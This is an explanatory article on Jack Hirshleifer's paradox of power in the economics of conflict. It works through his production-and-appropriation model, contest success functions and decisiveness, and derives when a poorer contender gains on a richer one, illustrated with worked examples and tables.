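# Hirshleifer's paradox of power: when the weaker side of a conflict gains on the stronger, and when it does not

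## Producing, taking and the model of continuing conflict

The paradox of power is a result in the economics of conflict, which studies how people, groups and states divide their resources between making things and fighting over them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer named it in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, even though one might expect a struggle to make the strong stronger and the weak weaker. Hirshleifer's explanation was that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. He added that the richer side does gain ground once conflict is decisive enough. Both findings come from a model of four equations that he had been developing since the late 1980s.

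### Two ways of getting income

A farmer can get grain by growing it or by taking a neighbour's. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compared this choice to a race, which a runner can win by going faster or by tripping up the opponent. Francis Edgeworth had already divided self-interested action in 1881 into "contract", where the people affected consent, and "war", where they do not. In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto wrote that human effort goes either into producing goods or into appropriating goods that others have produced.

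The economics that grew out of their work continued to study contracts but stopped studying war, as Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) complain at some length in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. Standard models assume that the law protects property perfectly and at no cost, so nobody in them has to guard a field or hire a lawyer. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict by the way its inputs combine. A bricklayer's labour and bricks work together to make a wall, whereas the arms of two hostile states work against each other, as do the legal budgets of two litigants. On this definition, wars, lobbying and lawsuits are all conflicts, and so is an arms race, even if nobody fires a shot.

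The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, best known for his work in econometrics, was probably the first to formally model the choice between producing and taking. He did so in a 1954 book on why some regions of the world stay poor while others grow rich. The University of Oslo's *Main research areas* credits the book with anticipating later research on strategic behaviour between countries. Hardly anyone took it up at the time, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, see "no discernible impact" from it.

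The work that did catch on began with Gordon Tullock, who in 1967 and 1980 analysed what economists now call rent-seeking: spending effort to win a privilege or a transfer, such as a monopoly licence, without adding anything to output. In Tullock's contests the value of the prize does not depend on anything the players do. Hirshleifer (1988), in *The analytics of continuing conflict*, let the contenders fight over income that they had themselves produced, so time spent fighting reduced the income they were fighting over. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, illustrated the difference by adding a contestant. In a rent-seeking contest the same prize is then split among more players, whereas in a contest over production the newcomer also adds to the total.

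### The four equations

The model has two sides, 1 and 2, which may be persons, tribes, companies or states. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a reconstruction of the 1991 model in the programming language R, sets it out in these equations:

R₁ = E₁ + F₁ and R₂ = E₂ + F₂

I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m) and p₂ = F₂^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

I₁ = p₁I and I₂ = p₂I

The top line is each side's budget. A side has a fixed amount of resources R for the period, which can stand for money, labour or time, and chooses how to divide it between productive effort E and fighting effort F. Fighting effort includes defence as well as attack, since guarding a harvest and raiding one both affect who gets it.

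The two sides' productive efforts together create a total income I. A is the general level of productivity, which rises with technical progress. The number s, which is 1 or more, measures how far the two sides' production depends on each other; Heley's example of a rising s is trade that links two nations more closely. At s = 1 there is no dependence, and with A = 1 total income is E₁ + E₂. If both sides put 50 units into production, income is 100, and it is also 100 if one puts in 90 and the other 10. At s = 2 the even division yields 200 and the 90–10 division only 160, so each side now has an interest in the other's productive work. A higher s also makes the total larger, which matters when comparing cases. Whatever the value of s, doubling both productive efforts doubles income.

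The formula for p₁ and p₂, called the contest success function, turns the two fighting efforts into shares. The shares depend only on the ratio of the efforts, so 20 units against 10 gives the same division as 2,000 against 1,000. If neither side fights, the formula would divide zero by zero, so modellers usually assume an even split. Hirshleifer also studied a version that depends on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio.

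The last line divides the income, on the strong assumption that everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool and each side's share depends only on how much the two sides fight. A side that put all its resources into production would get nothing if its opponent fought even a little.

### Decisiveness

The exponent m in the contest success function measures decisiveness: how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in winnings. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took the formula over from Tullock and called m the "mass effect parameter". Dividing p₁ by p₂ shows its role most plainly:

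p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

If side 1 fights twice as hard as side 2, its winnings are 2 times side 2's at m = 1, 4 times at m = 2 and 16 times at m = 4. An exponent below 1 shrinks the advantage, so at m = 0.5 twice the effort brings only about 1.4 times the winnings. The table converts these ratios into the percentage of total income that goes to the side with the larger effort.

| Decisiveness m | 10% more effort | Twice the effort | Three times the effort |
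|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 63% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 99% |

Equal efforts give equal shares at every m. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches one in which the stronger force takes everything, however slim its lead. Hirshleifer pointed out that this extreme case includes both Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat and auctions in which the highest bidder gets the whole prize.

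The exponent m also determines how much a side that is behind gains from an extra unit of fighting. When m is 1 or less, each unit adds less to the side's share than the one before. When m is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before until the side's share reaches (m − 1)/2m, and less after that. For m = 3, the turning point is a share of one third, which takes about 79 units against an opponent's 100.

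Garfinkel and Skaperdas report another way to understand m, from a derivation by Jia in 2005. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor has a suitable distribution, the result is exactly the contest success function, and a larger m corresponds to less randomness. When m is high, the side with less effort rarely wins by luck. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, although economists had long estimated production functions. The values in the table are illustrations.

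### Nash equilibrium

The four equations determine each side's income once both have divided their resources. To work out how they will divide them, Hirshleifer looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither side could raise its income by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium need not be good for either side. Hirshleifer often called it a Cournot equilibrium, after the French economist who had applied the idea to competing firms.

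Suppose two sides have 100 units each, and A, s and m all equal 1. If nobody fights, the pool is 200 and each side gets 100. This is not an equilibrium, because a side that moved one unit into fighting would, by the formula, take the entire pool of 199. If each side instead puts 10 units into fighting, the pool is 180 and each gets 90. But side 1's best reply to an opposing effort of F₂ is √(200F₂) − F₂, which is about 35 when F₂ is 10. If side 1 makes that reply and side 2 stays at 10, side 1's income rises to about 121 and side 2's falls to about 35. Side 2's best reply to 35 is about 49, and side 1's best reply to 49 is about 50. The adjustment stops when both sides are at 50, because the best reply to 50 is 50.

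In the model, as Caruso describes it in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, the two sides choose once, at the same time, and each expects the other to reason as it does. The sequence of replies is only a way of finding the equilibrium.

At that point each side spends half its resources on fighting, the pool is down to 100, and each side gets 50. If one side alone cut its fighting from 50 to 40, its income would fall to 48.9, and if it alone raised its fighting to 60, its income would fall to 49.1. Both sides would prefer the peaceful outcome of 100 each, but neither can bring it about alone.

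Each side's income is its share of the pool multiplied by the size of the pool. Moving a unit from production to fighting raises the share and shrinks the pool, each by some percentage. A side's best reply is the division of its resources at which these two percentages are equal. If each side puts 50 units into fighting and the pool is 100, one more unit of fighting raises a side's share by about 1% and shrinks the pool by 1%.

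Greater decisiveness shifts resources from production to fighting. In equilibrium, two equally rich sides each devote m/(m + 1) of their resources to fighting, whatever the value of s. At m = 4, each side uses 80 of its 100 units for fighting, and with s = 1 each is left with an income of 20. The extra fighting cancels out, so each side still gets half of the total income.

Skaperdas and Vaidya note that modellers usually keep m at or below 1 to ensure an equilibrium in which each side chooses one definite level of effort. Hirshleifer's model does not need that restriction. The logarithm of side 1's income is ln p₁ + ln I, and for any m both terms are concave in F₁, so each further unit of fighting raises ln p₁ by less, and lowers ln I by more, than the one before. Each side therefore has a single best reply to any positive effort by the other, and it makes sense to ask what happens at m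 = 2 or m = 4.

Fighting shrinks the prize in Hirshleifer's model, whereas in a contest over a fixed prize the loss is what the two sides spend on fighting. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, shows that when two nations fight equally well over an outside resource, with m = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize's value in equilibrium, provided that both have enough resources. If the prize is worth 100, the two nations spend 50 between them, and the prize is still worth 100 afterwards.

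### A share or a chance

The quantity p can be read as the share of income that a side takes in a continuing struggle, or as its chance of winning everything in a fight to the finish. Skaperdas (2006) says the two readings can be used "sometimes equivalently", and whether they are equivalent depends on the sides' attitude to risk. Suppose that one side puts four units into fighting, the other puts in two, and m is 4. Read as a share, p gives the side that fights less about 6 of every 100 units of income. Read as a chance, it gives that side all 100 units about once in 17 fights and nothing in the rest. The average is the same, so a side that cares only about its average income will choose the same fighting effort either way, but a side that fears ruin might not.

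Hirshleifer mainly had the share in mind. In a 1991 passage that Caruso quotes, he had the parties choose a steady strategy "along a continuum ranging between the extremes of struggle and accommodation", instead of the usual choice between war and peace. That is why the word "continuing" is in the title of his 1988 paper. This reading fits two neighbouring states that press each other over trade and territory year after year, while the other fits a lawsuit, which one party wins.

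The share reading also covers cases in which nobody fights openly. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that what would happen in a war affects each side's bargaining power and hence the terms of a peaceful settlement. Two armed states may divide a disputed income by treaty in roughly the proportions that their arms would have won them. They lose what the resources spent on arms could have produced, whether or not they fight.

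In this first form, the model covers only one period and two sides. Income does not add to anyone's later resources, fighting uses up effort without destroying goods or lives, and no ally, court or government intervenes.

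## The paradox of power, derived

When two sides start with equal resources, they end with equal incomes. The paradox concerns sides that start out unequal. Suppose that side 1 has 200 units and side 2 has 100. Production takes its simplest form, with s = 1 and A = 1, so the pool consists of whatever the two sides do not spend on fighting. Side 1's income is then

I₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m) × (R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂)

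Side 2's income follows the same formula with F₂^m in the numerator. The resources R₁ and R₂ enter only as a sum, so contributing 200 of the 300 units does not give side 1 a larger share. Its own wealth otherwise matters only because it limits how much side 1 can spend on fighting. As long as neither side reaches its limit, the rich side and the poor side face the same problem.

### The first-order conditions

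A side has made its best choice when moving one more unit from production to fighting would no longer raise its income. For side 1, the benefit of that unit is the increase in its share multiplied by the size of the pool. The cost is the part of the unit that side 1 would have kept if it had produced with it, which is p₁. Differentiating the contest success function shows that side 1's share rises at the rate m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

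(m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁) × I = p₁

and therefore

F₁ = m × p₂ × I

The same steps for side 2 give F₂ = m × p₁ × I. Economists call these equations first-order conditions. Since p₂ × I is side 2's income, side 1's best fighting effort is m times side 2's income. Heley gives the condition for any value of s, but writes one exponent as 1 − s when it should be 1/s.

In equilibrium both conditions hold. Dividing one by the other gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, and by the contest success function p₂/p₁ equals (F₂/F₁)^m. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, F₁/F₂ would be above 1 and (F₂/F₁)^m below 1, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if side 2 fights harder. The two sides must therefore fight equally hard, and each gets half of the pool.

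With p₁ = p₂ = ½, each side's fighting effort is F = mI/2. The pool is the combined resources minus the two fighting efforts, so I = R₁ + R₂ − mI. Solving for I gives

I = (R₁ + R₂) / (1 + m)

F₁ = F₂ = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

I₁ = I₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write the same solution in terms of the average of the two sides' resources, so two sides with 200 and 100 behave exactly like two sides with 150 each. They also warn that the equality may not hold when the two sides' productive efforts complement each other, as they do when s is above 1.

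At m = 1, each side puts a quarter of the combined resources into fighting and receives the same amount as income. If the sides start with 200 and 100 units, each fights with 75. The richer side has 125 left for production and the poorer side 25, which makes a pool of 150, and each side takes 75. The poorer side puts 75% of its resources into fighting and the richer side 37.5%.

Neither side can do better by changing its own choice. If the poorer side cut its fighting from 75 to 65, its income would fall to 74.3, and if it raised its fighting to 85, its income would be 74.4. The same changes would give the richer side the same incomes. If p stands for the chance of winning everything, the side with 100 units has an even chance against the side with 200.

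It is fair to ask how much of this result is already contained in the assumptions. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* raises the point about a contest over a fixed prize, where the equilibrium also doesn't depend on the two nations' wealth. It describes that independence as something "we have virtually assumed", because nothing in the model ties a nation's skill at fighting to its wealth. Hirshleifer's model also assumes that a unit of fighting effort is equally effective whichever side exerts it, and that all output is up for grabs. Together, these two assumptions imply equal incomes, at least while both sides still have something left to produce with.

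### Why the poorer side commits more of its means

The algebra shows that the efforts are equal but doesn't do much to explain why a poor side would choose to put so much into fighting. Suppose m = 1 and each side instead puts half of its resources into fighting, so the richer side fights with 100 units and the poorer with 50. The pool is 150, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the incomes are 100 and 50, the same two-to-one ratio as the resources.

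Neither side would stay there. If the poorer side produces one more unit, it keeps only a third of it, and its rival gets the rest. If it spends the unit on fighting instead, its share of the pool rises by enough to bring in about two thirds of a unit. The richer side keeps two thirds of each extra unit it produces and gains only a third of a unit from each extra unit it spends on fighting. So the poorer side shifts towards fighting and the richer side towards production, until each spends 75 units on fighting. At that point, either side gains half a unit from an extra unit spent on production or fighting.

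The poorer side has two reasons to fight. It gives up little by not producing, since it would lose most of its output anyway, and fighting lets it take output from a rival that produces much more. Caruso considers the limit where the poorer side's resources shrink towards zero. The return on its production falls to zero (he calls it negative, but his formula gives zero), while the return on its fighting stays positive and equals the richer side's production divided by its fighting effort. If the richer side produces with 150 units and fights with 50, a newcomer with a single unit can take nearly 3 units of income by fighting, but would get nothing by producing.

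Caruso likens the poorer side's fighting to a tax on the richer side's production. In the example with 200 and 100 units, the richer side produces 125 and the poorer side 25, and each loses half of its output to the other. The richer side loses 62.5 and receives 12.5, so a net 50 units move from rich to poor. Garfinkel and Skaperdas similarly describe p as both the fraction of its own product that a side defends and the fraction of the other side's product that it seizes.

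The abstract of Hirshleifer's 1991 paper describes poorer contenders as "rationally motivated to fight harder", but in this version of the model the poorer side never puts more units into the fight than the richer side. It puts in the same number when it has enough resources to do so, and fewer when it doesn't.

The equal split also makes gifts pointless. If the richer side gave 50 of its 200 units to the poorer side before the conflict, both would have 150, and both would still end up with 75. New resources do little for the side that finds them. Suppose the richer side's 200 units grow to 240. Each side puts 10 more units into fighting, and production rises by the remaining 20, which the two sides split. The richer side gains only 10 from its 40 new units, and the poorer side gains the same amount.

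### Where equal incomes end

The poorer side can match its rival only if it has enough resources to do so. An equilibrium in which both sides still produce something is an interior equilibrium. If the poorer side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing, the equilibrium is a corner equilibrium. The switch comes when the poorer side's entire resources just equal the effort that the formula for F prescribes:

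R₂ = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

Rearranging gives R₁/R₂ = 1 + 2/m. Both sides keep producing only if the resource ratio (the richer side's resources divided by the poorer side's) is below this limit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas state the same condition in inverse form, where the poorer side must have more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side has. For m = 1 the limit is a ratio of 3, which is also Caruso's figure.

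| Decisiveness m | Fighting effort of each side, as % of combined resources | Income of each side, as % of combined resources | Resource ratio up to which incomes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 5 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 1.5 |

Greater decisiveness narrows the range because it makes both sides spend more on fighting, and the poorer side runs out sooner. At m = 4, a side with 100 units can just match the fighting effort of one with 150. Each side spends 100 units on fighting, the richer side produces the entire pool with its remaining 50 units, and each takes 25.

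In what Hirshleifer called the strong form of the paradox, two sides with unequal resources end up with equal incomes, so the income ratio (the richer side's income divided by the poorer side's) is 1. In the weak form, the richer side still has the higher income, but the income ratio is smaller than the resource ratio.

### The square-root rule

Beyond the limit, the poorer side would still like to move more units into fighting but has none left, so its first-order condition no longer holds. The richer side's condition still does. At m = 1 it can be solved exactly. The poorer side's fighting effort is R₂, the pool is whatever the richer side produces, R₁ − F₁, and the condition F₁ = p₂ × I becomes

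F₁ = R₂ / (F₁ + R₂) × (R₁ − F₁)

Multiplying out gives F₁² + 2R₂F₁ = R₁R₂. Adding R₂² to both sides turns the left side into a square:

(F₁ + R₂)² = R₂(R₁ + R₂)

So the total fighting effort, F₁ + R₂, is √(R₂(R₁ + R₂)). The poorer side's share of income is its own effort divided by that total:

p₂ = √(R₂ / (R₁ + R₂))

The poorer side's share of income is the square root of its share of the combined resources. With a ninth of the resources it gets a third of the income, and with a hundredth it gets a tenth. The income ratio is F₁/R₂, which works out as

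I₁/I₂ = √(1 + R₁/R₂) − 1

At a resource ratio of 3, the formula gives an income ratio of exactly 1, so it is continuous with the strong form. The table shows what happens to a poorer side with 100 units as its rival's resources grow, with m = 1 throughout.

| Resources (richer, poorer) | Fighting effort (richer, poorer) | Income (richer, poorer) | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1 |
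| 200, 100 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 1 |
| 300, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 1 |
| 800, 100 | 200, 100 | 400, 200 | 2 |
| 1,500, 100 | 300, 100 | 900, 300 | 3 |
| 9,900, 100 | 900, 100 | 8,100, 900 | 9 |

Once the poorer side has committed all its resources to fighting, the richer side outspends it, by more as the gap in resources widens. But the share of its resources that the richer side spends on fighting falls, from a third at a resource ratio of 3 to about 9% at a ratio of 99. Its lead in income grows much more slowly than its lead in resources. At a resource ratio of 99 the income ratio is 9, and doubling it would take a resource ratio of 360.

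At m = 1 the weak form holds however unequal the two sides are at the start. They end closer together because √(1 + R₁/R₂) − 1 is always smaller than R₁/R₂. In more decisive conflicts, with m high enough, the richer side can finish further ahead than it began.

If the two sides have resources of 100 and 1, the poorer side fights with its one unit and the richer side with about 9.05. This leaves a pool of 90.95, of which the richer side takes 81.9 and the poorer side 9.05, so a hundredfold lead has shrunk to a ninefold one. The richer side would end up with less if it put either less or more into fighting. If it matched its rival with one unit, the pool would be 99, but the two sides would split it evenly, leaving the richer side with 49.5. If it put in 20 units, it would take 95% of the pool, but the pool would shrink to 80 and its income would be 76.2.

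The poorer side would spend about 21 units against an effort of 9.05 if it had them. It also has no reason to give up. Hirshleifer showed in 1989 that one-sided submission is never an equilibrium with this contest success function, however lopsided the contest.

### The same contest over a fixed prize

The square root also turns up in *Contest Models of War*, where two nations with equal fighting skill compete for an outside resource at m = 1. That is no coincidence. At m = 1, a side's share of the total fighting effort is also its share of the pool, so p₁ × (F₁ + F₂) is simply F₁. Side 1's income can then be rewritten as

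I₁ = p₁ × (R₁ + R₂) − F₁

This is side 1's payoff, after subtracting its own effort, from a contest over a fixed prize worth R₁ + R₂, so the fight over production has the same solution as that contest. According to the notes, the poorer nation's resources limit its effort once they fall below a quarter of the prize's value, which here happens when the resource ratio exceeds 3.

The two contests give different results when both contenders are poor compared with the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the nations have 200 and 100 units. Both spend everything, the richer nation wins two thirds of the time, and their expected gains, after subtracting what they spent, are about 467 and 233. These gains are in the same proportion as their resources, which the notes call "scarcely paradoxical". In Hirshleifer's model, the two sides cannot both be this poor relative to the prize, because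 their own resources make up the prize and the richer side always holds at least half of it. When the prize comes from outside, the paradox needs at least one contender rich enough not to spend everything.

### Gaining ground and being better off

A side can catch up with its rival without gaining from the conflict. The natural benchmark for a gain is the side's income under secure property, where each side puts all its resources into production and keeps what it makes. With s = 1 and A = 1, a side with 100 units would then have an income of 100. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a similar benchmark, the amount each side adds to production, which is what a competitive market would pay it if property rights were perfectly enforced.

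Measured this way, both sides lose when resources are 200 and 100 and m = 1. The richer side's income is 75 instead of 200, and the poorer side's is 75 instead of 100. The poorer side's share of total income rises from a third to a half, but the total falls from 300 to 150. Hirshleifer's claim was only about relative position. A small nation that fights a much larger one to a standstill, as he said Vietnam did, may fit the claim and still be poorer than it would have been in peace.

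In an interior equilibrium, each side's income is (R₁ + R₂)/(2(1 + m)), so the poorer side ends up with more than its initial resources, R₂, only if the resource ratio R₁/R₂ is above 1 + 2m. At m = 0.5 that means a ratio above 2, while incomes are equal at ratios up to 5. With resources of 300 and 100, each side spends about 67 units on fighting, which leaves a pool of about 267, and both end with about 133. Compared with secure property, the poorer side has gained 33 and the richer side has lost 167.

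At m = 1, the poorer side ends up with more than its peacetime income only if its rival starts with more than three times its resources. The two sides' incomes are equal only up to that same ratio, so in a contest this decisive, the poorer side can match its rival's income or exceed its own peacetime income, but not both. In the table, the side with 100 units breaks even against a rival with 300, doubles its income against one with 800, and gets nine times its peacetime income against one with 9,900. It gains more against a richer rival because there is more to take and the rival finds it worthwhile to defend only part of it.

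When m is above 1, the poorer side can gain only in the corner, where it produces nothing itself. The break-even ratio follows from the richer side's first-order condition, which makes its fighting effort m times the poorer side's income. If the poorer side exactly breaks even, its income is R₂, so the richer side fights with mR₂. The poorer side's share of the pool is then 1/(1 + m^m), so for its income to be R₂ the pool must be (1 + m^m)R₂. All of that comes from the richer side, which therefore needs resources of mR₂ for fighting and (1 + m^m)R₂ for production. The break-even ratio is

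R₁/R₂ = 1 + m + m^m

The poorer side breaks even when its rival has 3 times its resources at decisiveness m = 1, 7 times at m = 2 and 31 times at m = 3. At m = 2, a side with 100 units ends up with exactly 100 against a rival that has 700. The rival puts 200 units into fighting and keeps 400 of the remaining 500, which leaves 100 for the poorer side. If the rival had 600, the poorer side would be worse off than under secure property.

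The richer side does not gain at any value of m. In an interior equilibrium it gets half of a pool smaller than the combined resources, and even half of the combined resources would be less than it started with. In a corner equilibrium its rival produces nothing, so the richer side's income is its own resources minus its fighting effort and the share its rival takes. With resources of 100 and 1 and m = 1, the richer side loses 18.1 units, half spent on fighting and half taken by its rival.

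These comparisons affect which peace terms each side would accept. With 200 and 100 units and m = 1, both sides would prefer keeping what they produced to fighting. With 300 and 100 units and m = 0.5, the poorer side would reject that arrangement because it would lose 33 units. The richer side could make up the difference by transferring 50 units a year, which would leave them with 250 and 150, both more than the 133 each gets from fighting. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that without a higher authority, a contract holds only to the extent that the parties can enforce it themselves.

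## How decisive a conflict must be for the richer side to pull ahead

At m = 1 the poorer side closes part of the gap however far behind it starts. Hirshleifer wrote in the abstract of his 1991 paper that the richer side gains relatively only when decisiveness is "sufficiently high", without specifying how high. The model's equations imply that in the simplest case, with s = 1, the richer side can extend its lead only if m is above 3 and its initial lead is neither too small nor too large.

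### The threshold at m = 3

As long as both sides still produce, their incomes are equal and the richer side has lost its whole lead. It can pull ahead only in a corner equilibrium, where F₂ = R₂. The richer side's condition is still F₁ = m × p₂ × I, and the pool is now R₁ − F₁. Write r for the resource ratio R₁/R₂ and f for the ratio of fighting efforts F₁/F₂. The poorer side's share is 1/(1 + f^m), so dividing the condition by R₂ gives

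f = m(r − f) / (1 + f^m)

and, after multiplying out,

f^(m+1) + (1 + m)f = mr

This equation determines f for any m and r. The income ratio is f^m, from the contest success function. At f = 1 the equation gives r = 1 + 2/m, the point at which the poorer side has put all its resources into fighting.

The richer side extends its lead if f^m is greater than r. Replacing r with the expression from the equation and rearranging turns this into

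f^(m−1) × (m − f) > m + 1

When m is 1 or less, the left side is never positive, because f is at least 1 in the corner. For larger m, the left side is greatest at f = m − 1, where it equals (m − 1)^(m−1). So the richer side can pull ahead only if (m − 1)^(m−1) is greater than m + 1. This condition fails at m = 2 (1 against 3) and at m = 3 (4 against 4), and holds at m = 4 (27 against 5).

At m = 3 the two sides of the inequality are equal only at f = 2, which corresponds to a resource ratio of 8. Suppose the richer side has 800 units and the poorer side has 100. The poorer side fights with all 100 and the richer side with 200, which leaves a pool of 600. Twice the effort brings 8 times the winnings, so the incomes are about 533 and 67, and the richer side keeps its 8-to-1 advantage. At any other resource ratio above 1, its proportional lead shrinks.

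Raising m has two opposing effects. A given lead in fighting effort brings a larger lead in income, but the richer side has less reason to build up a lead in effort, because its best effort is m times the poorer side's income, and that income shrinks as conflict becomes more decisive. To keep an eightfold lead in income, the richer side's effort must be the m-th root of 8 times its rival's. At m = 2 it needs 2.83 times its rival's effort but chooses only 2.13, so its lead shrinks. At m = 4 it needs 1.68 times and chooses 1.87, so its lead grows from eightfold to about twelvefold.

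The next table follows two sides with 400 and 100 units through rising values of m.

| Decisiveness m | Fighting effort (richer, poorer) | Income (richer, poorer) | Income ratio | Share of all resources spent on fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83, 83 | 167, 167 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 124, 100 | 153, 124 | 1.24 | 45% |
| 2 | 151, 100 | 173, 76 | 2.29 | 50% |
| 3 | 155, 100 | 193, 52 | 3.73 | 51% |
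| 4 | 153, 100 | 209, 38 | 5.46 | 51% |
| 100 | 106, 100 | 293, 1 | 277 | 41% |

The richer side keeps its fourfold lead only in the last two rows. At m = 2, a side that fights twice as hard takes 80% of the income, which would strike most people as decisive, yet the richer side's lead still shrinks from fourfold to 2.29-fold. Estimates of m, such as those from battles, are needed to judge whether m ever exceeds 3 in real conflicts.

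### Why very large leads still shrink

When m is above 3, the condition f^(m−1) × (m − f) > m + 1 holds for a range of effort ratios, and therefore for a range of resource ratios. Here are the ranges for a few values of m.

| Decisiveness m | Resource ratio at which the poorer side runs out | Resource ratios at which the richer side's lead grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | none (the lead holds steady at 8) |
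| 3.5 | 1.57 | about 2.8 to 63 |
| 4 | 1.5 | about 2.2 to 235 |
| 5 | 1.4 | about 1.7 to 3,100 |

At the lower end, the sides have nearly equal resources, so the poorer one can match or nearly match the richer one's fighting effort, and the contest success function has little or no difference to magnify. At m = 4, a side with 180 units against 100 still loses ground, while one with 250 against 100 gains.

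More surprisingly, a very large lead can also shrink. With resources of 100,000 and 100 at m = 4, the richer side fights with about 525 units, roughly half a percent of what it has, and takes 99.87% of the pool. Its income is about 757 times the poorer side's, so its thousandfold lead has shrunk by about a quarter.

To keep the lead at 1,000, the richer side would need to put about 562 units into fighting. The extra 38 units would win it only about 32 units of income, because it already takes more than 99% of the pool and its rival has only 131 units left to lose.

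The equation for f shows that, in general, however decisive the conflict, the richer side's lead in income is smaller than its lead in resources once the resource ratio r is large enough. When r is very large, the term f^(m+1) is much larger than the other term, so f grows roughly like the (m + 1)-th root of r. The income ratio then grows roughly like r^(m/(m+1)), and this exponent is below 1 at every finite m. At m = 4 it is 0.8, so among very unequal sides a tenfold increase in the resource ratio multiplies the income ratio by only about 6.3.

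### Ratios, shares and absolute gaps

With resources of 100,000 and 100, the ratio seems a poor guide to who dominates. The richer side has 99.90% of the resources before the conflict and 99.87% of the income after it. It still has about 99,300 units, and the poorer side could not threaten it. But the poorer side has turned 100 units into 131, which leaves it nearly a third better off than it would have been under secure property. It is fair to say both that the poorer side gained on its rival and that the richer side overwhelmed the poorer one.

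The ratio is the right measure of whether inequality grows or shrinks in proportion, and it matters most when one round's income becomes the next round's resources. It is less useful for judging who could defeat whom, since an advantage of 1,000 to 1 is hardly more decisive than one of 757 to 1.

Measured in units instead of proportions, the richer side never extends its lead at all, at any value of m. In the corner its income exceeds the poorer side's by

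I₁ − I₂ = R₁ − F₁ × (1 + 2/m)

The richer side's fighting effort F₁ is at least R₂, so the income gap is always smaller than the initial resource gap, R₁ − R₂. With resources of 400 and 100 units, the initial gap is 300. At m = 4 the income gap is about 171, even though the ratio of the richer side's holdings to the poorer side's has risen from 4 to 5.46. The ratio rises because the poorer side loses a larger share of its resources, 62% compared with 48% for the richer side.

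### Very decisive conflicts

As m grows, the richer side needs a smaller margin in fighting effort to take nearly the whole pool. At m = 100, the side with 400 units fights with about 106 against its rival's 100, and this 6% margin wins it 99.6% of a pool of 294. The poorer side's income equals the richer side's fighting effort divided by m, so it falls towards zero. The richer side's income approaches R₁ − R₂, which is 300 here, because it in effect matches its rival's entire resources with an equal amount of its own and keeps the rest.

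Hirshleifer thought something close to this happens in battle, where he saw an enormous gain in going from slightly fewer forces than the enemy to slightly more. In the model, a side with even a small resource advantage can secure that gain once m is high enough. At m = 100, the poorer side can no longer match its rival if the resource ratio is above 1.02.

In the limit, where the stronger force takes everything for certain, the richer side has no best choice of effort, because any effort above 100 units wins the whole pool and halving the excess over 100 wins just as much. The model approaches this case smoothly, but has no equilibrium there in which each side chooses a definite effort.

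*All-pay war* (Hodler and Yektas, 2012) keeps the rule that the country with the stronger military receives all production, and changes what the countries know. Each country knows how well both sides can produce and fight, but not how many resources the other has. The outcome is uncertain because neither country can be sure of its opponent's strength. In Hirshleifer's contest, read as a chance of winning, the uncertainty comes from luck.

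In the working-paper version, Hodler and Yektas find a modified form of the corner, in which the country with a comparative advantage in warfare (the one that gives up less production for its military strength) puts everything into warfare when its resources are low. In Hirshleifer's model with a very high m, a poorer side that does this is left with almost nothing, but with private information it has a real chance because its rival may have even less.

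### What decisiveness costs

When two sides have similar resources, a more decisive conflict makes both put more into fighting and leaves both with less income. In any interior equilibrium, such as the one between two equally rich sides, fighting takes a share m/(1 + m) of all resources. Raising m from 1 to 9 increases that share from half to 90% and cuts each side's income to a fifth of its level at m = 1.

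Two nearly equal sides in a very decisive conflict use almost all their resources on fighting. With 101 and 100 units and m = 100, each uses about 99.5 units this way, and they split a pool of about 2.

The share of resources spent on fighting rises with the number of contestants. Hausken modeled a group of identical agents who all fight one another over their joint output. Each agent puts a share m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)) of its resources into fighting, where n is the number of agents and m is the decisiveness of the conflict. For two agents this is m/(1 + m), and for five it is 80% at m = 1 and 94% at m = 4. Hausken explains that when decisiveness is low, the agents split the output almost evenly, so each does well to produce. As decisiveness rises, the split depends more on fighting, and agents shift resources into it. The share spent on fighting levels off below 100% because there is no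 income unless someone produces.

The result is different when resources are very unequal, because the poorer side can spend only what it has and the richer side does not need to outspend it by much. As m grows without limit, total spending on fighting approaches twice the poorer side's resources. If the sides have 400 and 100 units, the share of all resources spent on fighting rises to about 51% as m increases, then falls back towards 40%. If they have 9,900 and 100, greater decisiveness lowers this share over most of its range, from 10% at m = 1 to about 4% at m = 4 and 2% in the limit.

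This qualifies one of Hirshleifer's general conclusions. *Jack Hirshleifer*, a tribute page from UCLA Economics, quotes him as writing that peace is more likely when decisiveness is low, the stakes are small or the technology favours defence. If peace means spending little on fighting, the equations support his claim about decisiveness when the two sides have similar resources. When one side is far richer, a more decisive conflict wastes less because it leaves the poorer side with nothing.

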